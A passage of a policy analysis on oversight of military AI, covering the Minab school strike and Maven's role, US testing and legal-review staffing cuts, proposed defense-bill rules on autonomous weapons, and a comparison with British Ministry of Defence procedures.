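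### What part AI played at Minab

No public evidence shows that an AI model mistook the school for a military building. Investigators considered the possibility early on, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted in the Oman Observer). The officials also said that Claude, which worked with Maven to identify points of interest, does not directly create targets.

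Former officers told Albergotti (2026) much the same thing in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They thought the base had probably been on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but if they compared it only with old information, they would have had little reason to object.

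In the later reports, AI has a more indirect role. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not for Minab. If that is right, their mistake resembles the omission errors in the flight simulator, since they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence.

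But three of CNN's sources said that personnel ignored repeated alerts, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The two accounts may be compatible, because software can warn that a file is old without detecting that the building has become a school. But they suggest different remedies. Better software would help if no useful warning appeared, but if officers dismissed a clear one, the department needs a rule that stops them from doing so.

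It is less clear whether Maven recommended this target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it did, but describes AI's role as unresolved while the Pentagon's inquiry remains unpublished. If Maven did recommend the site, it may have used the same outdated data as the officers. The public also does not know whether a language model summarized any document about the school. The military may not always be able to tell either. Airwars reported that a spokesperson, asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq, said the military could not determine whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

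### What Minab shows about the procedures

The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to coordinates that people give them. They could have passed every test and legal review and still have hit the school, because the error was in the target. Senior review would not have helped either, since it covers neither this kind of missile nor decision-support software. The remaining safeguard was a person judging the particular attack, which is the safeguard the American position relies on most.

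Several people probably had the chance to object, including analysts, lawyers and the final reviewers. If they all worked from the same outdated file, another approval would have done almost nothing to expose the error, but someone with a recent photograph could have caught it.

Such a check need not be expensive. If an analyst took 30 minutes to compare a target with current imagery and search for it online, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or a single eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. That is a lot of staff time at the start of a war, but it would cost little compared with the strikes themselves. The platform could also block the release of a fixed target until someone had entered the date of the latest image and signed for it. Commanders would need an exception for emergencies, and the platform would record each one.

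Legally, it is also hard to argue that verifying the target was not feasible when there were years of public evidence about the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, so the attack could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply, and the mission did not have the department's unpublished report.

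### The September hearing and the five-second proposal

On September 16, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. According to Oliverio, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) included Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but no serving defense official, so lawmakers did not hear how the department checks its targets.

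Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when operators are rushed. It wants Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defenses.

A minimum review time does little good unless operators also have information to check a target against and permission to reject it. The proposed minimum of five seconds might be enough for an operator to notice that a drone is diving at an ambulance, but it is far too short to discover that a building on an old target list is now a school. Israeli operators reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target from the Lavender software, four times the proposed minimum. Mako and Al-Thani cite a reported error rate of 10 percent for Lavender.

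### The reply that people err without AI

Human judgment without AI has a poor record too. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. In the CNA study of Afghanistan that the commission cited, misidentification by people also caused about half of the civilian-casualty incidents.

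Albergotti draws a similar lesson from Minab, writing that people missed subtle changes in satellite images and failed to use public information that a deeper search would have found. Reuters, for example, found the school in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check military databases against public services such as Google Maps and pass any conflict to a person. According to Erfan's summary, Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that reexamines the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies that human reviewers missed.

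This is a good argument for building such tools, and it is compatible with the complaint about overreliance. Software that engineers have designed and tested to find outdated files can save lives, but if officers merely assume that a program will find them, people can die even when the program works exactly as its makers intended.

The public evidence on whether Maven identifies targets better than people is limited and old. Wilbanks and Chappell report that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Current versions may be much better. The early tests also did not cover the most relevant case, an analyst working with Maven, who might correct its mistakes or accept them.

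A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would have banned lethal autonomous weapons that operate without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could have waived the ban only if, among other conditions, the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained operators. The Senate's defense bill adopted the ban without the waiver, so it presumably dropped the error-rate comparison as well.

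The department could run a better comparison with recorded targets whose true identity it knows. One group of trained analysts would work without the software, a second would work with it, and the software would also work by itself. The test set should have a realistic share of civilian sites and include some outdated files, such as one that still lists a clinic as the barracks it used to be. Half of each group should work at the pace of the first day in Iran. Testers would count the civilian sites that each group approved and the military targets it missed.

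The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose analysts alone wrongly approve a share *p*₁ of civilian sites and analysts with software a share *p*₂. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly this many judgments on civilian sites:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the software cut wrongful approvals from 2 percent to 1 percent, *n* would be about 2,300 sites per group. At 50 sites per analyst, each group would need 46 analysts, and somewhat more in practice because each analyst's mistakes tend to be similar. The department could afford this for software it uses on thousands of targets.

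A lower error rate would still not guarantee fewer civilian deaths, because the software also allows more attacks. A force that strikes 100 targets a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong makes two mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but raises the number of strikes to 1,000, the force makes 10. Supporters could answer that faster strikes may shorten a war or destroy missiles before anyone can fire them. To test that claim, investigators would need to compare civilian harm with what each campaign achieved, and to know which strikes relied on AI.

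## Whether the department has the staff and the duty to follow its own procedures

The department can compare strikes made with and without AI only if it employs people to investigate them. Testing and legal review need staff too. Since early 2025 the department has cut several offices that check its weapons and operations, while ordering more autonomous weapons and asking for them sooner.

### Fewer testers

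On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, to shrink from 94 people to 46. The smaller office would have 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found the office was doing redundant work that no statute required and that slowed weapons delivery. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs properly.

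The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, though Congress can provide more than the department asks for.

The staff cut has a reasonable defense. DOT&E runs few tests itself. The services' test organizations fly the drones and fire the missiles, while DOT&E approves plans, observes and judges the results. Program managers also lose time when they have to answer similar questions from several offices. At 1,700 working hours a year each, the remaining 46 people could give each of the 173 systems DOT&E oversaw in September 2025 about 450 hours, or 11 weeks of one person's time, compared with about 920 hours before the cut. Both figures are too high, because some of the staff manage the office, answer Congress and write the annual report, but they suggest that DOT&E can still check systems, though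 less thoroughly.

Eleven weeks may be enough to review a truck, but a reviewer of a learned target recognizer has to make sure the hidden test images do not overlap with the training images, compare the simulation with real flights, and repeat some of this work whenever engineers retrain the software. Few people can do all of that, and private companies pay them well. If an office of 94 people had four such experts and three left, its staff would shrink by only 3 percent, but it would lose most of its ability to judge AI.

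Before these cuts, GAO, the congressional auditor, had already found weaknesses in how the department managed AI. In June 2023 it reported that the department lacked department-wide guidance for acquiring AI. That December it reported that officials had not formally defined and identified the department's AI workforce, which makes it hard to know how many AI testers the department has or lacks. The shortage of AI specialists, including the vacancies in the office overseeing responsible use of AI, therefore has causes that predate the present administration, although cutting the test office is unlikely to have eased it.

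### Civilian-harm staff and military lawyers

In 2022 the department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan called for placing specialists with military commands to study where civilians live and what they depend on, and to help investigate strikes that may have gone wrong. Congress wrote one part of it, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law. Wilbanks and Chappell report that resources for the work have "drastically diminished" since early 2025, though the laws and policies formally remain in effect.

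Hegseth has said his priority is to free troops from restrictions, and at Quantico in September 2025 he told senior officers that he would get rid of overbearing rules of engagement. But specialists who map schools and water plants do not decide when a soldier may shoot. Even a very aggressive commander can want to know that the building next to an enemy base has become a school. No one can say whether a larger staff would have prevented the strike in Minab, since someone would still have had to check that particular file, but keeping such information current was one of the plan's purposes.

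The amount of work has also grown. Wilbanks and Chappell cite Airwars' finding that the United States and Israel struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, or 425 a day. If one strike in 100 needed a full civilian harm assessment, and each took one investigator two weeks, the 170 assessments would take 340 weeks, enough to occupy seven people for a year. The real share may be higher or lower, but a small office would quickly fall behind, and commanders would get the lessons from the first week of the war far too late to use them.

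In February 2025 Hegseth also removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He sought new candidates for all three services, including the Navy, whose top lawyer had already retired. These officers head the organizations that perform legal reviews of weapons. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders, and he considered the officers he was replacing poorly suited to advise on those orders. Reed said that someone who intends to break the law gets rid of the lawyers first.

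Neither statement shows whether the dismissals affected weapons reviews. Career lawyers do most of that work, and there is no public evidence that the dismissals changed the outcome of any review. A secretary is also entitled to legal advisers whose judgment he trusts. But the dismissals could make reviewers more lenient even if nobody orders them to approve a bad weapon. A colonel who has seen two generals lose their jobs may write "acceptable with training" about a drone that the office would have sent back to the engineers last year, and nobody outside the office would know.

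Federal law forbids anyone in the department to interfere with the top uniformed lawyers' independent advice, but it does not guarantee that those lawyers keep their jobs after giving it, or protect their staff from other assignments. In September 2025 the department agreed to lend up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. Most of them probably never reviewed weapons, but others have to take over their work, and weapons review is a small specialty with few people to spare.

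### When the buyer also runs the test

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because many members did not trust the services to judge weapons they badly wanted. The Sergeant York, a radar-guided Army anti-aircraft gun, shows why. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it in 1985, after the department had spent about $1.8 billion and realistic tests had revealed how poorly it performed. The Army had strong reasons to continue the program. It needed an air-defense gun, had defended this one for years and had nothing else ready.

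The same pressures now apply to drones, which Hegseth has put under a single portfolio manager. Having one manager for many programs could improve testing, since a fault found in one drone's software could quickly lead to checks on the rest. But a manager whose success depends mainly on the number of drones delivered will see every failed test as a delay. Any buying office has this conflict, and the usual remedy is to have someone else run the operational test.

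The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could weaken that remedy. Its approved mission, according to a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent, includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission statement mentions speed, scale and cost but not testing. The department wants the command to have "service-like authorities", powers similar to those the Army or Navy uses to develop and buy equipment. It plans to send its choice of commander to the president by January 7, 2027.

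Months before Hegseth announced his plan, the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted its own version, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reported that the command would have special powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment. In Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), a committee staff member described the testing powers more cautiously as "some test and evaluation authorities".

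The commander's authority over testing may turn out to be broad. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary of the Senate bill by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, describes the commander as the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The commander could also buy a limited amount of test and prototype equipment, with no single contract above $20 million. If the summary is accurate, one officer could buy a prototype, decide whether it had passed its tests and then help supply it to the rest of the military. The contract limit offers little protection, because $20 million would buy 400 drones at $50,000 each.

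Bias can enter such tests without anyone lying. Suppose the command sets up a trial that a substandard drone has only a 5 percent chance of passing. The drone fails, engineers adjust something minor and the command tries again. If the adjustments make no real difference and the command stops at the first success, the chance that the bad drone passes within five attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent

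An officer who reports only the last trial may sincerely believe the engineers solved the problem. An outside tester would want to see all five results and would probably demand a new, larger trial of the final version.

Involving the command closely also has advantages. Its crews would know how people use drones in the field, and they could tell engineers about a confusing display the same day. There are precedents in Special Operations Command, which has bought its own specialized equipment since the late 1980s, and Cyber Command, which later received limited buying powers. Under the Senate plan, the new command would supply drones for use "through other combatant commands," so the officers who took them to war would often not be the ones who had tested them.

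The Air & Space Forces Association, which opposes the new command, sees that separation as a weakness. Its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* quotes General Deptula's warning that the systems risk being "separated from the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight". His concern is military effectiveness, but it applies to testing as well. A drone tested by specialists on a desert range might reach a commander in the Pacific who doesn't know how it performs over water. That commander would need an honest account of the drone's limits, but the supplier would have an interest in understating them.

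The command could run its own tests fairly if someone outside it set the passing standard in advance, kept the hidden test set and saw every result. DOT&E would be the obvious choice, but it would have to put the command's weapons on its oversight list. It now oversees only a small share of the fast-track programs and has half the staff it used to.

### What a waiver removes

The urgent-need waiver removes only the senior reviews. The weapons legal review and the rules on testing, training and controls still apply, so on paper a weapon that receives the waiver must meet nearly the same standards as one that went through the whole process.

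If the Army obtained a waiver for its radar-hunting drone, it would still have to test the drone under realistic conditions, but the three officials who normally sign the approval to field a weapon would not have to check the results before soldiers launched it.

Waiving the review is defensible in an emergency. If enemy radars were guiding missiles at American aircraft every night, waiting two months for signatures could lead to more deaths than a hasty decision would. But without a time limit, a waiver granted during a crisis could still cover the drone five years later, long after the Army had time for a full review. If waivers lapsed after, say, six months, the Army could still act quickly in a crisis but would need a full review to keep using the drone.

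Congress has required the department to keep its defense committees informed about the directive and its use:

- Under the defense act for fiscal 2024, the secretary must notify the committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.
- The fiscal 2025 act requires the periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The fiscal 2026 act added a notice for waivers of the directive. The Institute for Law & AI lists this "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the act's notable AI provisions, along with a framework for assessing AI models.

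These duties matter because a deputy secretary who knows that a hostile committee chair will read about a waiver has a reason to write a convincing justification for it. If the department has already completed the revision that NSPM-11 ordered, the committees should also have heard about it within a month, even though the public has not. But the notices go to a small number of lawmakers and staff, and some of the details are likely to be classified. The notices also give Congress no power to stop a decision, so a committee that objects to one still has to persuade the rest of Congress to act.

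### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved much stronger rules on June 10, 2026. Section 1647 of its defense bill would write the department's review process for autonomous weapons into law and extend it to AI used in targeting. According to the Arms Control Association, the section largely follows a bill by Democrats Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The committee also adopted substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly.

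Much of the text resembles Directive 3000.09, so the differences are what matter.

| Subject | Senate committee's text | Difference from the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", plus "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | The first phrase would become law, and the second is new |
| Means to intervene | Ways to supervise and stop the system, fail-safe manual control, monitoring data for the operator | The directive lets a weapon finish an attack alone within its limits |
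| Records | Data and logic behind the selection of targets | The directive requires auditable data sources and design but has no separate rule for logging each selection |
| Testing | DOT&E must ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy | The standard is similar, but one independent office becomes responsible for it |
| Targeting software | Reviewed and sorted into two tiers according to risk | Outside the directive |
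| Incidents | A central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | The directive has no equivalent |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one | The directive has no such ban |

Extending the review to targeting software would close the largest gap in the present system, but it would also create a great deal of work. Officials would classify each system by how much human judgment is needed to limit the risk to troops and civilians, so software that suggests buildings to attack should get more scrutiny than software that sorts photographs. Wilbanks and Chappell think the Senate proposals still give too little attention to the early stages of targeting, when AI may help decide which places people look at. A person who carefully approves the final step may not notice an error made much earlier.

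The record-keeping rule is harder to follow than it sounds. For the radar-hunting drone, engineers could save the last image, the strength of the radar signal, the software version and the recognizer's confidence score, but not a list of reasons, because a learned recognizer does not produce one. The drone also destroys its memory when it hits the target, so it would have to send the record first. A compressed image of 200 kilobytes takes 16 seconds to send over a weak link that carries 100 kilobits a second, and jamming may block it altogether. Even so, a partial record from most attacks would be far better than none. It would have helped investigators determine whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya were choosing their own targets, and it would help do the same for an American drone.

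The incident repository is cheap and could be very useful. If a drone does something dangerous once in 300 flights, a unit that flies it 100 times has a 72 percent chance of never seeing the problem. If 10 units each fly it 100 times and pool their reports, the chance that none of them sees the problem falls below 4 percent. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills someone. Civil aviation has collected them since 1976 through a confidential system run by NASA, and pilots use it partly because they can report their own mistakes without much fear of punishment. A military repository would need similar protections, since a crew that expects discipline for a near miss is unlikely to report it.

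How much the department can learn from the repository will depend on what counts as an incident. Wilbanks and Chappell found that most of the Senate proposals focus on technical failures, and few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too heavily on AI. The missiles that hit the school in Minab worked as designed, and Maven may have as well. If officers could report only malfunctions, the repository might never include the Minab strike, the worst known disaster of the war.

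The nuclear ban would apply to any AI "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Hardly anyone in American politics openly wants a machine to make that decision. The department's 2022 nuclear policy already kept a human in the loop, and the ban would make that sensible policy harder to abandon. But AI could influence a launch without deciding it. In 1979 a training program on a computer at the American air-defense headquarters displayed what looked like a massive Soviet attack, and officers had minutes to work out that it was false. The ban would not cover a warning system that made a similar mistake today. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee also did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

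The proposals differ most over exceptions. Coons and Reed would have exempted some continuously supervised weapons if the secretary found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and Congress, after being notified of their intended use, did not object. That would reward a service for proving that its weapon was better, but the soundness of the exemption would depend on the quality of the comparison. Gillibrand's bill would let the department delay telling Congress about certain high-consequence AI when immediate disclosure could endanger national security.

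The committee's ban on lethal autonomous weapons has no waiver, but it applies only to weapons that use lethal force without *appropriate* human judgment. Officials do not need a waiver to field a weapon if they can decide that the commander's judgment before launch was appropriate. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), takes its definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word from the directive, so arguments about when a drone has "selected" its own target would continue under it.

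The Senate Armed Services Committee did not intend its new review rules to slow the military down. Its summary lists them just above a plan to deploy agentic AI across the department "at scale and speed". The committee also asks for a study of whether troops who use AI lose essential skills, which matters because the procedures rely on people who can tell when the software is wrong.

### Where the defense act stands

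The full Senate never voted on these rules as a separate bill. BillTrack50 (2026) shows that on July 23, the day after the House passed its own bill, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the committee's bill. Negotiators then worked from the House bill and the committee's version, and released a 4,110-page agreed text on December 8. Section 1647 may have changed in those negotiations, and no version of it binds the department until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

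That had not happened when the text came out. The House Rules Committee planned to meet the next day, and the Senate wanted to combine the defense act with other legislation, including a government funding measure (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

The agreed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives testing a good deal of attention, with sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports, a repository for test data with regional test hubs, and places to test small drones. Section 226 deals with autonomy requirements for unmanned boats. Another section would change the existing requirement for an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for selected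 programs. Such a pathway could suit AI very well if it meant frequent automated tests and close monitoring after fielding. It could also become a way to test less, depending on who selects the programs and who judges the results.

The House bill included a proposal to update the directive and an incident-reporting program for AI systems, which Representative Sara Jacobs championed. Both chambers therefore entered negotiations wanting some way to learn from AI failures, which makes that idea more likely to survive than the Senate's detailed rules on human control.

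### Law or policy

A directive binds everyone in the department, and an officer who ignores it can lose a promotion or face discipline. But the leaders it restrains can also rewrite it, and the public might not learn of the change for months. The department showed in its dispute with Anthropic that it dislikes limits it does not control, so it is reasonable to worry about whether its own limits will last.

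The Center for American Progress and others want Congress to make the important limits permanent by statute. The best reason is that the pressure to drop a safeguard is greatest in a war that is going badly, which is also when the safeguard matters most. A secretary could not quietly repeal an act of Congress in the middle of such a war. Program managers could also design a weapon with a recorder and an abort function knowing that the requirement would outlast the current leadership.

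Supporters of relying on department policy reply that Congress writes laws slowly and sometimes badly. If a 2016 law had required a live radio link to every armed drone, it would have seemed prudent then, but it would now prohibit even weapons that stay within a small, empty patch of sea and switch themselves off on time. A numerical limit, such as a 1 percent error rate, would become outdated even sooner. The department can correct a policy within weeks and can adjust classified details that Congress could never debate openly.

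This is a strong argument against writing technical standards into law, but a weaker one against a statute in general. The department could have rewritten its 2012 directive at any time, yet it took more than 10 years to issue a substantially revised version. Congress passes a defense act every year and could use it to fix a bad rule. Finding room for the fix in a bill thousands of pages long would be difficult but not unusual.

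A more serious objection is that a law can also go unenforced. DOT&E is a statutory office, but Hegseth could still halve its staff because the statute gives it duties but no minimum size. Congress established the civilian-protection center by law, yet the field of civilian protection has still lost much of its funding. If the department broke a new law on autonomous weapons, an outsider would struggle to get a court to intervene, since American judges rarely review decisions about military operations and a plaintiff might be unable to prove which software the military had used. Congress would have to enforce the law by withholding money, blocking nominations or holding hearings. That takes cooperation between the parties and a working relationship with the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes that relationship over the past year as "marked by public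 disagreements and frustrations."

Duties that should not change with technology belong in law. The law should require independent judgment of the tests, make waivers expire, and have the department promptly tell Congress about them, keep records, and count its failures. The directive and its manuals can then specify technical details, such as how many trials a recognizer needs and how to test it in snow. Such a law would slow commanders very little, because most of it concerns who checks the work and what they record.

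Congress would also have to fund the testing, because a defense authorization act sets policy but provides no money. The annual act could order DOT&E to test every targeting program realistically while a separate spending bill left the office too small to do so. Over the next few years, spending bills may affect the safety of these weapons more than the exact wording of section 1647.

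## How British Ministry of Defence procedures compare

The British Ministry of Defence applies one policy to all its AI, from personnel software to missiles, and has no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. It also applies its ordinary safety rules and carries out the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires. British rules therefore cover targeting software that the American senior review leaves out. But the ministry publishes much less than the Department of Defense about who approves a weapon and how the weapon performed in tests.

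| Subject | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy | A directive on autonomy in weapons | One policy for all military AI |
| Software that suggests targets | Outside the directive | Inside the policy |
| What triggers senior approval | The weapon can select and engage targets by itself | The ethical risk that remains after safeguards |
| Legal review | Required by department policy, for weapons | Required by treaty, for weapons, means and methods of warfare |
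| Human involvement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Public reports on operational tests | Yearly, from DOT&E | No close equivalent |

### One policy for all military AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five principles. Teams must assess how an AI system affects people, including the targets of an attack (human-centricity). Named people must answer for what the system does (responsibility) and know enough about it to do their jobs (understanding). Those in charge must also reduce unintended bias and harm and show that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

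The Ministry of Defence's principles lack the detail an engineer needs, so the ministry followed them with a rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The public version, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, dates from November 2024. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice, and several of the most useful safeguards are only recommended.

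JSP 936 covers software that recognizes objects in surveillance images, learning algorithms in autonomous systems, and decision-support tools that propose courses of action. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. British engineers would have to assess the risks of a program that finds rocket launchers whether they put it in a drone or on a server, whereas the American senior review would apply only to the drone. The rulebook also covers large language models and reinforcement learning, two techniques that the department's manual on operational testing of AI leaves for later.

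The ministry's procedures cover so much that giving every tool the same scrutiny would be unworkable. The ministry therefore makes the effort proportionate to the risk, and lets teams "tailor" requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk.

This flexibility makes it hard to know what the rules require in practice. A cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Under the note, teams that fall short should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A team could therefore skip a compulsory test this year, plan to do it next year, and still be following the note. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the requirements and the practical challenges of implementing them.

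Part 2 of the rulebook, JSP 936, contains the ethical risk assessment toolkit that teams use to decide how dangerous a project is. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a research tool made with the ministry's science laboratory, lists Part 2 as unavailable to the public. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners that follows the rulebook, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The ministry promised to review the rulebook at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026. No later version appears to be public.

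### Who approves a British AI weapon

A project team must assess the ethical risks at the start, considering how bad each could be and how likely it is. The overall rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary (a top civil servant) or, by exception, ministers |
| Major | A body for the whole of defense, such as the committee that approves large investments |
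| Moderate or minor | The organization running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The rating is for residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team can therefore easily underrate the risk of a project whose main safeguard is a person. Suppose 5 percent of a program's suggested targets are wrong, and the team assumes officers will reject nine out of ten of those. About one strike in 200 would then hit the wrong target. If officers under pressure reject only half, it would be about one in 40. Experiments on automation bias suggest that half may be closer to the truth, but a team that assumed nine out of ten could send the project to a lower level for approval.

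JSP 936 gives "special attention" to AI that applies physical force, but the duty to refer such a project to the ministry's AI policy unit appears to depend on the project's residual risk rating. If the Royal Navy rated an armed drone boat's residual risk as moderate, it might be able to approve the boat itself. In the United States, an offensive boat that selected its own targets would go to three senior officials however safe the U.S. Navy thought it was, unless it received a waiver. Both processes depend on an accurate first judgment by the organization that wants the weapon, about the weapon's intended use in the United States and about its risk in Britain.

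Each of the Ministry of Defence's major organizations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its projects have proper assurance. All had done so by the time the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organization's executive board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. The ministry does not appear to publish these statements or the ratings of individual weapons.

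The senior officers are not independent, because each works for an organization that wants to use AI. JSP 936 recommends an independent ethics check for large or risky projects but does not require one. The ministry also has an ethics panel of outside experts and officials. According to the 2022 policy, the panel is advisory and had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety.

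Staffing is another uncertainty. When the ministry issued JSP 936, it had not set competency profiles for any AI-specific role, so it lacked a common standard for judging reviewers' qualifications. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) warn that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training, skills and technical assurance. At that point, the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the organizations furthest ahead in applying the policy.

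JSP 936 has one firm rule for emergencies. If an AI system is causing severe harm or behaving outside acceptable bounds, users must stop using it until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

### What Britain means by "fully autonomous"

The 2022 policy states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them." This seems stricter than the American position, which prohibits no class of weapon. How much stricter is unclear because the ministry has not precisely defined "fully autonomous."

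The policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets "without context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The commander of the imagined radar-hunting drone exercises that kind of control before launch. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but the British ministry could decide that the commander's settings were enough and that the drone was not *fully* autonomous. What the pledge prohibits therefore depends largely on how much human involvement the ministry considers appropriate.

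A briefing by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology lists Phalanx, an automatic shipboard gun, among the systems Britain operates. The US Department of Defense would call it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The ministry defends this kind of system with the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defenses may have to fire faster than a person can react. This exception is sensible, but it means the pledge does not guarantee that a person approves each shot.

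*Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the policy's wording on human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The wording is vague, but not meaningless, because JSP 936 requires a team to state, for every agreed use of a system, where people are involved and who is accountable. If the use changes, the team must examine the question again. An investigator could compare that statement with what happened in an attack, but the public cannot, because the ministry does not publish the statements.

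The ministry's 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, which hardly any machine could do at the time. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI said this definition was out of step with those of other governments. JSP 936 sets a lower threshold, requiring only that a system can act on high-level goals and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. But this description is used to determine how all kinds of autonomous machines are managed, including unarmed ones, and the rulebook does not define the point at which a weapon becomes fully autonomous.

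### What Parliament found

In December 2023 the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published *Proceed with Caution*. It supported the ministry's aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible but found that the ministry fell short in practice. The committee was surprised that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. It proposed defining a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction by an operator. The radar-hunting drone would meet this definition, which is close to the American one.

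The committee also wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, British leadership on international rules, and a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It thought the ministry's purchasing system was poorly suited to AI and short of expertise in software and data.

In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition and argued that existing law already prohibited the behavior that worried the committee. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* said the government was working with allies on norms and standards so that illegal, unsafe or unethical uses are "identified, attributed and held to account". The government also kept its existing policy that nuclear weapons will remain under human political control regardless of how Britain uses AI.

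The 2022 policy gives three reasons to avoid a definition: countries will struggle to agree on one, technology may overtake it, and others may find ways around it. The American experience partly supports this, since arguments about scattered tanks and "intended" use come from the directive's definitions. But the department has had a definition since 2012, and it has not stopped the United States from developing autonomous weapons. The definition is useful because it lets an official look at a drone's design and say whether a senior review applies, whereas nobody can test the British pledge in the same way.

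In January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee published a report on AI capacity and expertise in British defense. It found a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it was doing, and it called for better skills, data and relations with smaller companies. Members worried more that the ministry would adopt AI too slowly than that it would field an unsafe weapon, so ministers can cite this report to support moving faster and another parliamentary report to support caution.

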